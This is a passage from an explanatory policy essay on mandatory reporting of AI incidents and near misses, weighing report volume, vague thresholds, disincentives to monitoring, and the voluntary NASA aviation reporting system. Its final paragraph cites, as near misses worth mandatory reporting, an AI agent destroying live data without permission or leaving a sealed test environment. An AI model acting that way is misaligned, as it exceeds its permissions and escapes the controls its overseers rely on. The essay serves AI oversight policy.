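The main practical objection to requiring reports of harmless failures is their volume. A service that handles a million tasks a day and fails harmlessly in one of every 10,000 would generate 36,500 reports a year. At half an hour each, reading them would occupy about ten officials full-time, for a single company. The threshold for reporting would also be hard to set. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of assessing uniformly what counts as serious, and "almost serious" would be even vaguer.

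A broad reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for failures. Better monitoring would give a company more to report, and lawyers might use those reports against it. Without monitoring, it could truthfully say it knew of no failures. To reduce this concern, the Commission's template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. Detailed reports could also reveal private data, or a weakness that attackers could use before anyone fixed it.

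Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report unsafe events. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The system is voluntary, so its success is stronger evidence for confidentiality and protection from punishment than for mandatory reporting.

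For AI, mandatory reporting is most justified for a short list of near misses that could easily have been disasters, such as an agent destroying live data without permission or leaving a sealed test environment. These should be rare enough for officials to read every report. For common, minor failures, companies could submit yearly totals along with the number of tasks their systems performed. Without the number of tasks, a regulator couldn't compare failure rates, the same problem that arises when comparing Waymo with Zoox by counting disengagements alone.
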